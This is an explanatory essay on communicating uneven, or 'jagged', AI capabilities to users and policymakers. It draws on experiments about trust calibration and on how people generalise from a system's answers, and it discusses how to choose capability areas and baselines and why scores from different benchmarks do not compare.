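# Communicating Uneven AI Capabilities to Users and Policymakers

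## What uneven capabilities are and what it means to be miscalibrated about them

An AI system can match experts at one kind of work and fail at another that people find easy. A capability profile describes how well a system performs in each of several areas, where an area is a kind of task for which someone reports performance separately, such as translating letters or summarising contracts. People have capability profiles too, but theirs follow a familiar pattern. Someone who can prove theorems can nearly always do long division, and people who hire mathematicians assume this without thinking about it. A system's capabilities are uneven, or "jagged", when its strong and weak areas differ markedly from the human pattern, so that success in one area predicts little about another.

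Uneven capabilities make an AI system hard to describe to nonexperts. An office worker has to decide which outputs to check, and an official has to decide what a public agency may use the system for. Both need to know which tasks it does well and which it does badly. Calling it "very capable" or "unreliable" will mislead them about some of those tasks.

### How "jagged" came into use

In the 1980s, well before today's chatbots, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that engineers could get a computer to play checkers or pass an intelligence test at an adult's level far more easily than they could give a machine the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement evolved so long ago that people use them without effort and mistake them for simple skills, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. The paradox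 suggested a rule of thumb, that reasoning is easier for machines than perception and movement. No rule that simple separates the strengths and weaknesses of large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text. A model can do well at one desk task and badly at another that the same person does that afternoon.

The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 experiment with management consultants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues worked with the Boston Consulting Group to test 758 of its consultants. Everyone first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4 (the most capable model available at the time), or with GPT-4 and some instruction in prompting.

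About half of the consultants then worked through up to 18 tasks around a new shoe, from brainstorming ideas to drafting a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 did this sort of thing well. Consultants who had it completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and human graders scored their answers 32% higher on average. (Accounts of the 2023 working paper, such as MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*, give a gain of up to 40%.)

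The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most room to grow, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the material. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants picked the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus the instruction. For the two AI groups combined, the drop was 19 percentage points. The abstract's phrase "19% less likely" understates this, because 19 points is more than a fifth of 84.5.

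The polish of the answers did not reveal which ones were wrong. Graders who did not know the correct solution rated the AI users' recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, even among consultants who had picked the wrong brand.

The experiment has one task outside the frontier, chosen because GPT-4 would fail at it. It therefore shows that skilled people working in their own field can miss the limits of a system's competence, but not how often they encounter those limits. Its evidence about where GPT-4's limits lay in 2023 is now out of date. Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured whether AI helped or hurt the people using it, whereas a capability profile records how the system itself performs. These results can differ because a careful user may catch errors that a hurried one passes on.

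In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, called the systems themselves "jagged intelligence". He wrote that they do some things extremely well by human standards and fail catastrophically at others, "and it's not always obvious which is which" (Metz, 2026, *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*). He contrasted this with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood.

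Metz gives an example of what most people meant by the phrase. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI answered five of the six questions at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They advised him to walk.

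### What the gaps look like in late 2026

Blunders of that kind have become a poor guide to the strongest systems. Metz reported in April 2026 that many of the weaknesses people had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were already gone. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who had used it before the launch, judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work that can be done on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) still found important areas where it fell well behind people. But he wrote that the jaggedness was no longer about simple errors or hallucinations (confident false statements), "which makes it harder to describe."

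Mollick's best illustration is a literature course with 6,000 pages of reading that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. Mollick asked the model to recreate it in a fun and engaging way. It produced a website covering the 35 major works on Auden's list, with annotations drawn from Auden's published scholarship, which Mollick thought would have taken people months. He checked it himself and with other AI systems and found no major errors. Yet the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and when he asked for something beautiful, he got a children's game about ringing bells. When asked why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, the model wrote confident readings that ignored what Auden had said. Each fix took minutes, but the model had identified none of these problems unprompted. Mollick also could not always tell whether he was looking at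 a weakness of the system, a difference of taste or his own vague instructions.

Some gaps are more mundane. Mollick's earlier essay *The Shape of AI* (2025) describes AI doing systematic reviews, which pool the results of many studies, more accurately than human reviewers. The AI could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. Those two gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors but still ruled out full automation.

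In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published new results that show the same pattern as the Auden website and are more systematic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast progress and say it is becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises press coverage of the update, models kept improving exponentially on some capabilities but remained weaker at judgment than at coding. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap probably comes from training, where developers can automatically reward a model for code that passes a test but have no comparable check on whether a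 research direction was worth choosing.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, is more sceptical. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), she argues that puzzling and unhumanlike failures "have not gone away" as the systems have progressed. She cites Apple researchers who found that models did substantially worse on simple arithmetic problems after the researchers added irrelevant details, for instance that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average. She also doubts the evidence for the successes. The test questions may have been in a model's training data. GPT-4, for example, did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones. A system can also be right for the wrong reason, as when a network that classified skin lesions had learned to associate malignancy with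 a ruler in the photograph.

Mollick has better evidence than Mitchell on simple errors in the strongest models, since Mitchell wrote five months before Fable 5.2 and drew her cases from older systems. But his evidence is also thin, because it comes from one practised user on tasks he chose himself. In September, Bhatia (2026) still wrote in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* that AI models can make basic blunders. Not everyone uses the strongest model, either. Downes (2026), in a commentary on Mollick's post, could not test the claims himself because he could not afford more than a few minutes of Fable at a time. Someone describing the cheaper system an office has bought may well find that it still makes the simple errors seen in older models.

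Mitchell's other claim still holds even as simple errors disappear. In people, she writes, one kind of skill can often predict similar skills, but in AI it does not. The Auden website fits this rather well: it contains months' worth of accurate scholarship, presented in a way that a competent teacher would have recognized as dull. Such failures are harder to describe to readers than simple errors. Wrong answers to trick questions about distance can be described in one line, and a tester can count them. It is harder to count the times a system produces accurate teaching material that nobody would enjoy and fails to detect the problem, and harder to convince a reader that this happens after an impressive demonstration.

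### Trust, reliance and calibration

The terms for describing a reader's miscalibration come from research on autopilots and factory controllers. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research in *Trust in automation* and defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system produces, for example by leaving the autopilot engaged or sending a machine-translated letter. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

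Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. Lee and See tell of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They call the opposite error distrust; "undertrust" is the clearer word, because a person can expect too little of a system without being suspicious of it. Their example is the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost the benefit of them. (Engineers also use "calibration" for whether a model's own stated confidence matches its accuracy, which is a separate matter.)

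The review's most useful idea for uneven systems is functional specificity, which is less famous than its others. A person whose trust has high functional specificity holds separate expectations for a machine's separate functions, while a person whose trust has low specificity trusts the whole system to the same degree. Calibration here therefore means that what a reader expects of the system in a given area matches how it performs there. Stating the expectation as a success rate is convenient because a tester can compare it directly with the measured rate.

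### An invented office assistant

In an invented example, an office uses an AI assistant for three kinds of work. The assistant succeeds in 95 of 100 letter translations, 70 of 100 contract summaries and 40 of 100 scheduling tasks across time zones. Its average success rate across the three is just over 68%.

A reader who expects 68% everywhere is right on average. That reader also undertrusts the assistant by 27 percentage points on letters and overtrusts it by 28 on scheduling. Suppose that somebody now tries to correct this by praising the assistant in general, or by warning against it in general. The reader's one expectation moves up or down, and the gaps move with it:

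| Expected success in every area | Letters (actual 95%) | Contracts (actual 70%) | Scheduling (actual 40%) | Average size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | undertrust by 55 | undertrust by 30 | no gap | 28 points |
| 68% | undertrust by 27 | undertrust by 2 | overtrust by 28 | 19 points |
| 95% | no gap | overtrust by 25 | overtrust by 55 | 27 points |

No figure in the first column does much better than 68%. The best is 70%, which still leaves an average gap of about 18 points. A little algebra shows why. Call the reader's single expectation *e*, the performance in each area *p*, and the average performance *m*. Then

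average of (*e* − *p*)² = (*e* − *m*)² + average of (*p* − *m*)²

General praise or warning can change only the first term on the right, which shrinks to zero when *e* equals *m*. The second term depends only on how far the areas lie from their average, so it could serve as a measure of unevenness. For this assistant, its square root is about 22 points. A reader can remove that part of the error only by holding different expectations for different areas.

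General corrections can help a reader who expects 95% success on every kind of task. Lowering that estimate to 68% shrinks the average gap between expected and actual success from 27 points to 19, but lowering it further widens the gap again. The 68% also assumes that the three kinds of task come up equally often. In an office where 90 of every 100 requests are about scheduling, five are for letters and five are for contracts, the assistant would succeed about 44% of the time, and a reader expecting 68% would be wrong even on average.

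Miscalibration does harm when people decide which output to rely on. Suppose the office manager uses output unchecked whenever she expects at least 80% of it to be right. Under that rule, she should send the letters as they are and check everything else. If she expects 68% accuracy in every area, she checks everything, including letters, which are right 95% of the time. If an enthusiastic sales talk leads her to expect 85% in every area, she checks nothing, even though 60% of scheduling tasks go wrong. No single level of trust leads her to the sensible policy, because she would check either all three areas or none.

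## What readers assume before they read the document

Most people guess how an AI system will do on a task they haven't tried from the few answers they have seen it give, their general opinion of machines, and their knowledge of which tasks other people find easy. Few have a separate expectation for each area. A writer who knows how people make these guesses can tell which are likely to be wrong and give those the most space.

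### From one answer to the next

After seeing how a model answers one question, people guess whether it will answer another correctly. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this guesswork the human generalization function. They write it as *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), the belief that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly, given its response to question *x*′.

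To measure it, the researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had responded to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of AI tests, which range from law and literature to logic puzzles. They gathered 18,972 of these before-and-after judgments.

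For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. When they did, their revisions followed a pattern regular enough for a small language model, BERT, to learn. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT correctly identified the pair that had about 81% of the time. It predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would probably change beliefs about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom would not change beliefs about arithmetic. Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones.

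These rules are sensible for judging a person but can fail for a model. After seeing Llama-2, an open model from Meta, correctly calculate an economic quantity, respondents became more confident that it could do a basic sum, but it got the sum wrong. Llama-2 also correctly tracked one footballer's position through a series of swaps, then failed a nearly identical puzzle about her teammate.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a more capable model can perform worse in practice. Suppose one model answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. A second model answers every arithmetic and multivariable calculus question correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable. The second model is at least as good on every question. A user who tries the first model soon learns to give it only arithmetic, while a user who sees the second handle advanced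 calculus concludes that it can do mathematics and gives it everything. If each user has 100 questions of each kind, the first model correctly answers all 100 it is given, and the second correctly answers 200 out of 300.

The second user has 100 more right answers than the first user, but also 100 wrong ones, so she is worse off overall only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. That is often the case with medical advice but seldom with brainstorming.

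The measured effect is much smaller than the example suggests. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's beliefs about them matched their answers, and varied how much a mistake mattered. For a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569 out of 1. For a user who insists on 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last at 0.379, behind the much smaller Alpaca at 0.392. At that setting the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be in answers that turn out to be wrong, so the gap amounts to a percentage point or two of extra confidence in GPT-4's mistakes. The calculation also used beliefs predicted by BERT rather than taken directly from respondents. These figures are therefore weak evidence that the problem is common, though the argument is still a sound warning that it can occur.

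### One opinion of the whole system

People also form a general opinion of a system and apply it to everything the system does. For *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer trivia questions alongside a partner, which was an AI system for some and another person for others. This was in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. The questions came in 16 sets of 12, each on art history, video games, cities or maths. After every set, participants estimated their own score and their partner's. The researchers chose AI systems that scored about as well in each topic as the human partners, so a difference in the estimates would reflect what people believed about AI.

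Participants who never saw their partner's real scores expected another person to beat them by 0.8 points out of 12 and an AI system to beat them by 3.0. The rest saw the real scores after each set and adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly. At the end, they still rated the stronger AI partners about 0.6 points above equally good human partners.

Participants noticed that their partner was better at some topics than others. But even after feedback, they expected an AI's abilities in the four topics to be much more closely correlated than a person's. After the first round, those with a weak AI partner lowered their estimates in all four topics. On average they already underestimated it at maths and video games, so disappointing results in the other topics made their estimates for those two less accurate. A general warning about an uneven system could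 easily make readers underestimate its strengths in the same way.

The AI partners in this experiment were about as uneven as the human ones. The experiment therefore shows that people expect an AI to be more uniform than a person, but it doesn't show how badly they would misjudge a system with a much stranger mix of strengths and weaknesses.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested a more uneven assistant. The 240 participants used it to check grammar, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures, with ten rounds of each task in varying order. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and said how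 likely they thought the assistant was to get the next one right.

Participants carried their opinions from one task to the next. Someone who finished one task 10 points more optimistic than another participant began the next about 3 points more optimistic, or 4 points in a simpler analysis that doesn't adjust for people who are optimistic throughout. Biswas and colleagues count any carryover as irrational. That is a strict standard, because a person who knows nothing about a new task might reasonably learn a little from the last one. But the more uneven the system, the less people can learn about one task from another, and a clerk who has just watched the office's AI assistant translate letters well will expect too much of its scheduling.

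This seems to conflict with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which, for most pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. The difference may be due to how much people saw. One answer about a sitcom is hardly evidence about arithmetic, but ten rounds with the same assistant are enough to form an opinion of it.

Participants' estimates also differed before they had seen any answers. Initial estimates were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. People who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire started out more optimistic too, so a writer should not assume that well-informed readers need less correction.

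### One update, worked by hand

Biswas and colleagues compared every change of belief with the change given by Bayes' rule, a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. That amount depends on how firmly a person holds the belief to begin with. To measure this firmness, the researchers asked people before each task what they would expect of the assistant if its next answer were right, and what they would expect if it were wrong.

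Take a reader who expects the assistant to be right 70% of the time. She says that one correct answer would raise this to 73% and one wrong answer would lower it to 63%. Those replies fit someone who has, in effect, already seen nine answers, of which 6.3 were right. One more right answer would make it 7.3 out of 10, and one more wrong answer would leave 6.3 out of 10. The general rule is

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (*n* + *t*)

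where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n* is the weight of the starting belief (here nine answers), and *t* counts the answers seen so far, including the new one. If the first answer is wrong, the change is

(0 − 0.70) / (9 + 1) = −0.07

and the reader should drop from 70% to 63%. On average, participants made only 0.52 of the change that Bayes' rule required. At that rate she would drop by about 3.6 points, to 66.4%.

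The shortfall grows as evidence builds up. Suppose the assistant gets three of its first ten answers right, as it did in the grammar task. Under Bayes' rule, the reader's estimate of its accuracy should fall to (6.3 + 3) / (9 + 10), or about 49%. If she makes only 0.52 of each change the rule requires, her estimate ends at about 59%, although the assistant is right 30% of the time.

The researchers calculated the required change from people's own answers to the hypothetical questions, so the reader in the example changed her estimate by about half as much as she had said she would. People may learn slowly, or they may exaggerate when they imagine how they would react. Either way, a writer who tells an optimistic reader about one striking failure can expect to lower the reader's estimate by a few points, which will seldom bring it down to the measured rate.

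### Whether mistakes on easy tasks count for more

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge AI by what is easy or hard for humans. This works for pupils, since one who gets an easy sum wrong is probably weak at maths and one who solves a hard problem is probably strong. Dreyfuss and Raux tested their claim about AI with 414 school maths problems. The version of ChatGPT they used in 2023 got 82% of them right, and its failures were unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do best on the problems that people find easy, so they overestimated it on those and underestimated it on the hard ones.

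The researchers then showed about 800 participants one ChatGPT success or failure, on either a very easy or a very hard problem, and let them revise an earlier estimate about another hard problem. A failure lowered estimates more if the problem was easy. The effect was 0.076 points for each percentage point of difficulty, which the researchers define as the share of people who get the problem wrong. About 9% of people failed the typical easy problem in this comparison and 77% failed the typical hard one, so a failure on the easy one lowered estimates by roughly 5 points more. Difficulty made a larger difference after a success. By the same calculation, a success on a hard problem raised estimates by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. Writers may therefore have more to correct after an impressive demonstration than after a silly mistake.

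In a second experiment, people had 60 rounds to learn when an AI was useful. It got 66% of problems right whether they were easy or hard, while humans got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. Dreyfuss and Raux introduced the AI to one group as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if being typed, and to another as a black box. By the end, 34% of the Morgan group chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The groups were small, with 59 and 58 people. In an earlier and larger sample, fewer people chose the AI for everything when it was presented as a black box, but no more of them found the best policy. Even so, a writer has little reason to give an uneven system a name and a personality.

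Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) also expected errors on easy tasks to reduce reliance more than errors on hard ones, but they did not find this effect in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and were randomly assigned to see it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The bidding rules gave them a financial incentive to bid what the chance was worth to them.

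The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the failed diagrams made little difference. People bid an average of 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones, but the difference was only about one cent before rounding and was not statistically significant (p = 0.161).

These two results conflict less than they appear to. If a person's estimate of her chance of winning 50 cents falls by 5 percentage points, that chance is worth 2.5 cents less to her. Anthis and colleagues designed their experiment to detect differences of about 5 cents. Their estimate of one cent has a standard error of about one cent, so it is compatible both with no effect and with the effect that Dreyfuss and Raux's figures imply.

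Averaging the bids may also have hidden an effect, because anyone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams had reason to bid less for those and more for complex ones, and the new diagrams included both. Two other results from the same experiment are weak evidence of an effect. Participants rated how useful they find AI before and after the experiment, and their ratings changed less favourably if they had seen easy failures (p = 0.036, one-sided test). Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy failures bid clearly less than those who saw five hard ones. That comparison was exploratory, but such people may well be among the readers of a document for nonexperts.

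Dreyfuss and Raux's third experiment, with about 900 parents and expectant parents, provides the best evidence that odd mistakes change what people do. All of them saw real answers from a parenting chatbot that had misunderstood the question. The answers were equally useless, but one group saw misunderstandings that a reasonable person might have had, and the other saw stranger ones. In the first group, 49% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% in the second. Because the experiment varied the strangeness of the mistakes but not the difficulty of the task, it does not settle the question about easy tasks. The three experiments together suggest that a mistake no human would make reduces trust in a system more than an ordinary one does, but only modestly.

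### Profiles that match expectations and profiles that are clear

To explain their result, Anthis and colleagues distinguish two things that could make an uneven system easier or harder to use. Alignment, in their sense, is how well the system's strengths and weaknesses match what a person already expects. Clarity is how certain the person is about what the system can do. People don't mind that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, because they already know this. In the experiment, the tool's failures on easy diagrams were contrary to expectations but followed a pattern that was easy to spot. People may have bid almost as much because they could see where the tool would fail.

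Anthis and colleagues proposed this after seeing the data and have not tested it. They suggest an experiment that makes the pattern of errors harder to spot, for example by tying failures to unusual characters in a diagram's labels. If they are right, clarity should matter more than alignment.

A writer cannot change how well a system matches people's expectations but can find out where it does not. A sentence is enough for the areas where it matches, because readers will correctly assume the rest. In other areas their assumptions will be wrong, so the writer has to name each area and say how the system performs there, even if the result looks too odd or trivial to mention.

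A writer can provide clarity if the failures have a pattern that readers can recognise in advance. An office worker who reads "It makes mistakes when a meeting involves more than one time zone" knows what to check. If the failures look random to a user, a description of the area will not help her pick out the bad cases, and the honest advice is to check all the output in that area. Clarity also carries a risk that is not obvious from its definition, because a person can be certain and wrong. A confidently written document that leaves out a weak area could make readers more certain without making them better calibrated.

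### Expecting the system to choose as a person would

These experiments all used tasks with right answers. But people also let AI systems make choices for them, such as how much to give away or how much risk to take, and then the reader has to predict a preference. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had 300 Americans make nine such choices for real money. They then predicted what GPT-4o had chosen, on average, when the researchers told it to decide on behalf of a human user. Accurate predictions earned a bonus.

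| Choice | People's own average | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens staked on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation in a game where cheating pays | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine cases, the average prediction was much closer to people's own choices than to GPT-4o's. In the gamble, people expected GPT-4o to take more risk than they did, but it took far less.

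Participants also projected their own tastes onto the system. If someone gave the stranger 10 tokens more than the average participant did, they predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more. People with more experience of AI did this about as much as the others. In September 2025 the researchers asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices instead. These participants projected their own tastes about as strongly, but their average predictions were much more accurate because the people they were predicting made choices similar to their own.

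GPT-4o had no information about the user it was choosing for, and a system with access to someone's past decisions might match that person's taste more closely. The researchers accept that newer models may match the average person better. They expect individual readers' errors to last longer, because readers with different tastes will keep making different predictions about the same system.

That error makes comparative wording risky. "More cautious than you might expect" will be true only for bold readers, so the writer should state what the system does by default. The problem may not shrink as systems improve. In He and colleagues' mathematical model, a system that moves closer to people's preferences can leave them worse off, because they respond by handing over more decisions than the improvement justifies.

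### Finding out what particular readers assume

Most of these participants were Americans recruited online. A writer can check for the same mistakes in other readers, but the staff of a particular office or ministry may believe something else. The mental models approach to risk communication is a way to find out what they believe. A mental model is a person's simplified picture of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the approach for hazards such as radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. They set out what experts knew, interviewed laypeople to find what they didn't know or had wrong, and wrote material to address that. Some people believed that radon contaminates a house permanently, which would make testing seem pointless, and more facts about lung cancer would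 not have corrected that belief.

The steps below adapt the approach to capability profiles and borrow questions from the experiments. Nobody has tested this combination, but the steps require only a few days and some willing readers.

1. Write down what the tests show about the system in each area, along with the decisions that readers will have to make. This takes the place of the experts' knowledge.
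2. Interview a few intended readers one at a time, and start with open questions: what would you use this for, and how do you think it would do? Let them bring up the areas and the problems. An interviewer who mentions time zones first will never learn whether the reader would have thought of them.
3. Then go through the areas and ask how many of 100 typical tasks the system would get right. Someone who gives nearly the same number every time has one opinion of the whole system. Ask why, because "computers are good with dates" is a belief the document can address.
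4. Show one real success and one real failure, and after each ask again about a *different* area. The changes show how the reader generalises. Leave this until after the open questions, since it will alter the answers.
5. If the system makes choices for people, ask readers what they would choose themselves and what they think it would choose.
6. Carry on until new interviews turn up hardly any new beliefs. Put the ones that matter into a short questionnaire for a larger group of readers, to see how common they are.

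The writer can then compare the answers with the test results. If a widespread belief is wrong and would change a decision, the correction belongs near the top of the document. For example, if most of the office thinks that a system good at languages must be good at calendars, the scheduling result should come before the translation result, even if the translations are more impressive. Correct beliefs need only a brief confirmation, and wrong beliefs that would not affect any decision do not need correcting.

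## Choosing the areas and the baseline

Once a writer knows what readers assume, the next step in preparing a capability profile is to divide the system's performance into areas and choose a baseline to compare it with in each. Both choices affect what readers conclude, even when the test results stay the same.

### Three kinds of list

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, by Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), is the most detailed proposal so far for measuring unevenness. It describes three ways to draw up a list of areas.

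A list of cognitive abilities takes its areas from the study of the human mind, such as reasoning, memory and knowledge of the world. Such lists are short and principled, which suits researchers and people in the industry who follow progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. But they may leave out skills that only machines have. It is also unclear whether a system that scores well on a memory test will do well at real work. For example, an office manager who reads that her AI assistant has poor "working memory" still doesn't know whether she needs to check its work on contracts.

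A list of practical skills, such as writing, coding and mathematics, is easier for users to match to their tasks, and many tests already measure these skills. But it is hard to decide how many skills to include. One American database of occupations lists 232 work activities, and its European counterpart lists about 14,000 skills. Any short selection from these is partly arbitrary and may go out of date as AI changes jobs and schooling.

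The third option, deployed impacts, groups tasks by what people and companies actually use AI for. Morris and colleagues think this could be especially valuable to policymakers, but it always lags behind events. An official deciding whether an agency may use AI for benefit claims will find little about claims in the usage data if no agency has tried this use yet.

For a document aimed at users, the best areas are usually practical skills, named in the readers' own words. Usage data can help select them. The invented office from earlier would see from a week's log of requests that its list needs letters, contracts and scheduling but can leave out poetry.

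### Profiles built from cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives cognitive profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The profiles cover ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 would count as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57.

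GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, 7 points for reasoning, 4 for working memory and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things. A reader who saw only the overall score of 57 might think it was mediocre in every area. The zero is more useful to an office, because that domain includes remembering a user's corrections and applying them later without a reminder. If a clerk told GPT-5 on Monday how a client likes to be addressed, the clerk could not count on it to get this right on Thursday unless the product around the model had stored the note.

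The total also depends on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to reward breadth, so speed counts as much as reading and writing. An office that cares only about reading, writing and accurate recall could average GPT-5's scores of 10 and 4 in those two domains and get 70% instead of 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer the score as a prediction of which jobs AI will automate.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates the tasks as well as the systems. It points out that an average score reveals little about any one task. The model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on an American mathematics competition, but that figure doesn't help estimate its chances on a particular question, even one known to be very easy.

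They therefore wrote 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Each scale rates a question from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A puzzle such as "all A are B, some B are C" may be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other people's minds. The researchers used a language model to rate 16,108 test questions on these scales. They then plotted how each AI system's success changed with the level of demand, and used the curves to estimate its abilities.

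In their simplest illustration, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the task needs level 4 on the second scale and the system has level 2. Someone who compared only the averages would expect it to succeed, because its average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25.

Across 15 language models, predictions based on these demand levels were better than those from other automated methods, particularly for new kinds of task. But the best predictions came from a statistical model trained on the ratings, and few readers could make the comparison unaided. They would have to rate their own work on 18 scales, with labels such as "Calibrating knowns and unknowns" and "Conceptualisation learning abstraction" (*Scales++*, 2025). The writer can instead rate the readers' typical tasks, find those that demand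 more ability than the system has, and name them in the document.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies a similar approach to jobs, with eight dimensions. The AI systems it assessed had similarly shaped profiles at different overall levels. Language and general knowledge were among the strongest dimensions, while planning and object permanence (the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight) were among the weakest. If this pattern is common, a writer describing a new system could begin by testing the weak areas of the previous one. This would only be a start, because similar profiles on eight broad dimensions could still hide large differences on particular tasks.

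### How many areas a reader can use

These cognitive schemes have between 8 and 18 headings, and the OECD's scheme for policymakers has 9. Morris and colleagues consider 10 to 20 manageable. Using too few areas can hide a serious weakness in an average, but readers can't quickly take in a profile with too many. Their reasoning is plausible, but they did not test it on readers.

It makes more sense to choose areas based on the decisions readers face. The office manager in the earlier example uses output unchecked when she expects at least 80% of it to be right. Her assistant gets 70% of contract summaries right. Suppose that figure is the average of 90% for leases and 50% for employment contracts, in equal numbers. Then the document should list them separately, because she can use the lease summaries as they are but needs to check the others. If scheduling succeeds 45% of the time for meetings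 with Asia and 35% for meetings with America, one entry is enough, because she will check both.

Each extra area also needs its own tests. If 100 test tasks are spread evenly over 20 areas, each area gets five, and one more failure lowers that area's success rate by 20 percentage points. Adding areas does not help with failures that readers cannot predict, such as those that *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) traces to small changes in phrasing, length or formatting.

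### Why percentages from different tests don't compare

Writers who have settled on a list of areas often put a published test score for each side by side, which can badly mislead readers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects. In one table, these percentages look like marks on the same scale and seem to show that the model is good at exams and poor at practical work.

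The first figure is the share of questions that the model answered correctly. The second is the share of projects on which evaluators judged its work at least as good as a human professional's. No one is an expert in all the disciplines on the exam, so almost any individual would score far below 74.2%. On the freelance index, a second, equally good professional would score between 50% and 100%, because each would match or beat the other on at least half of the projects. Fable 5.2 therefore falls short of professionals, but probably by less than its 58.7-point gap from 100% suggests.

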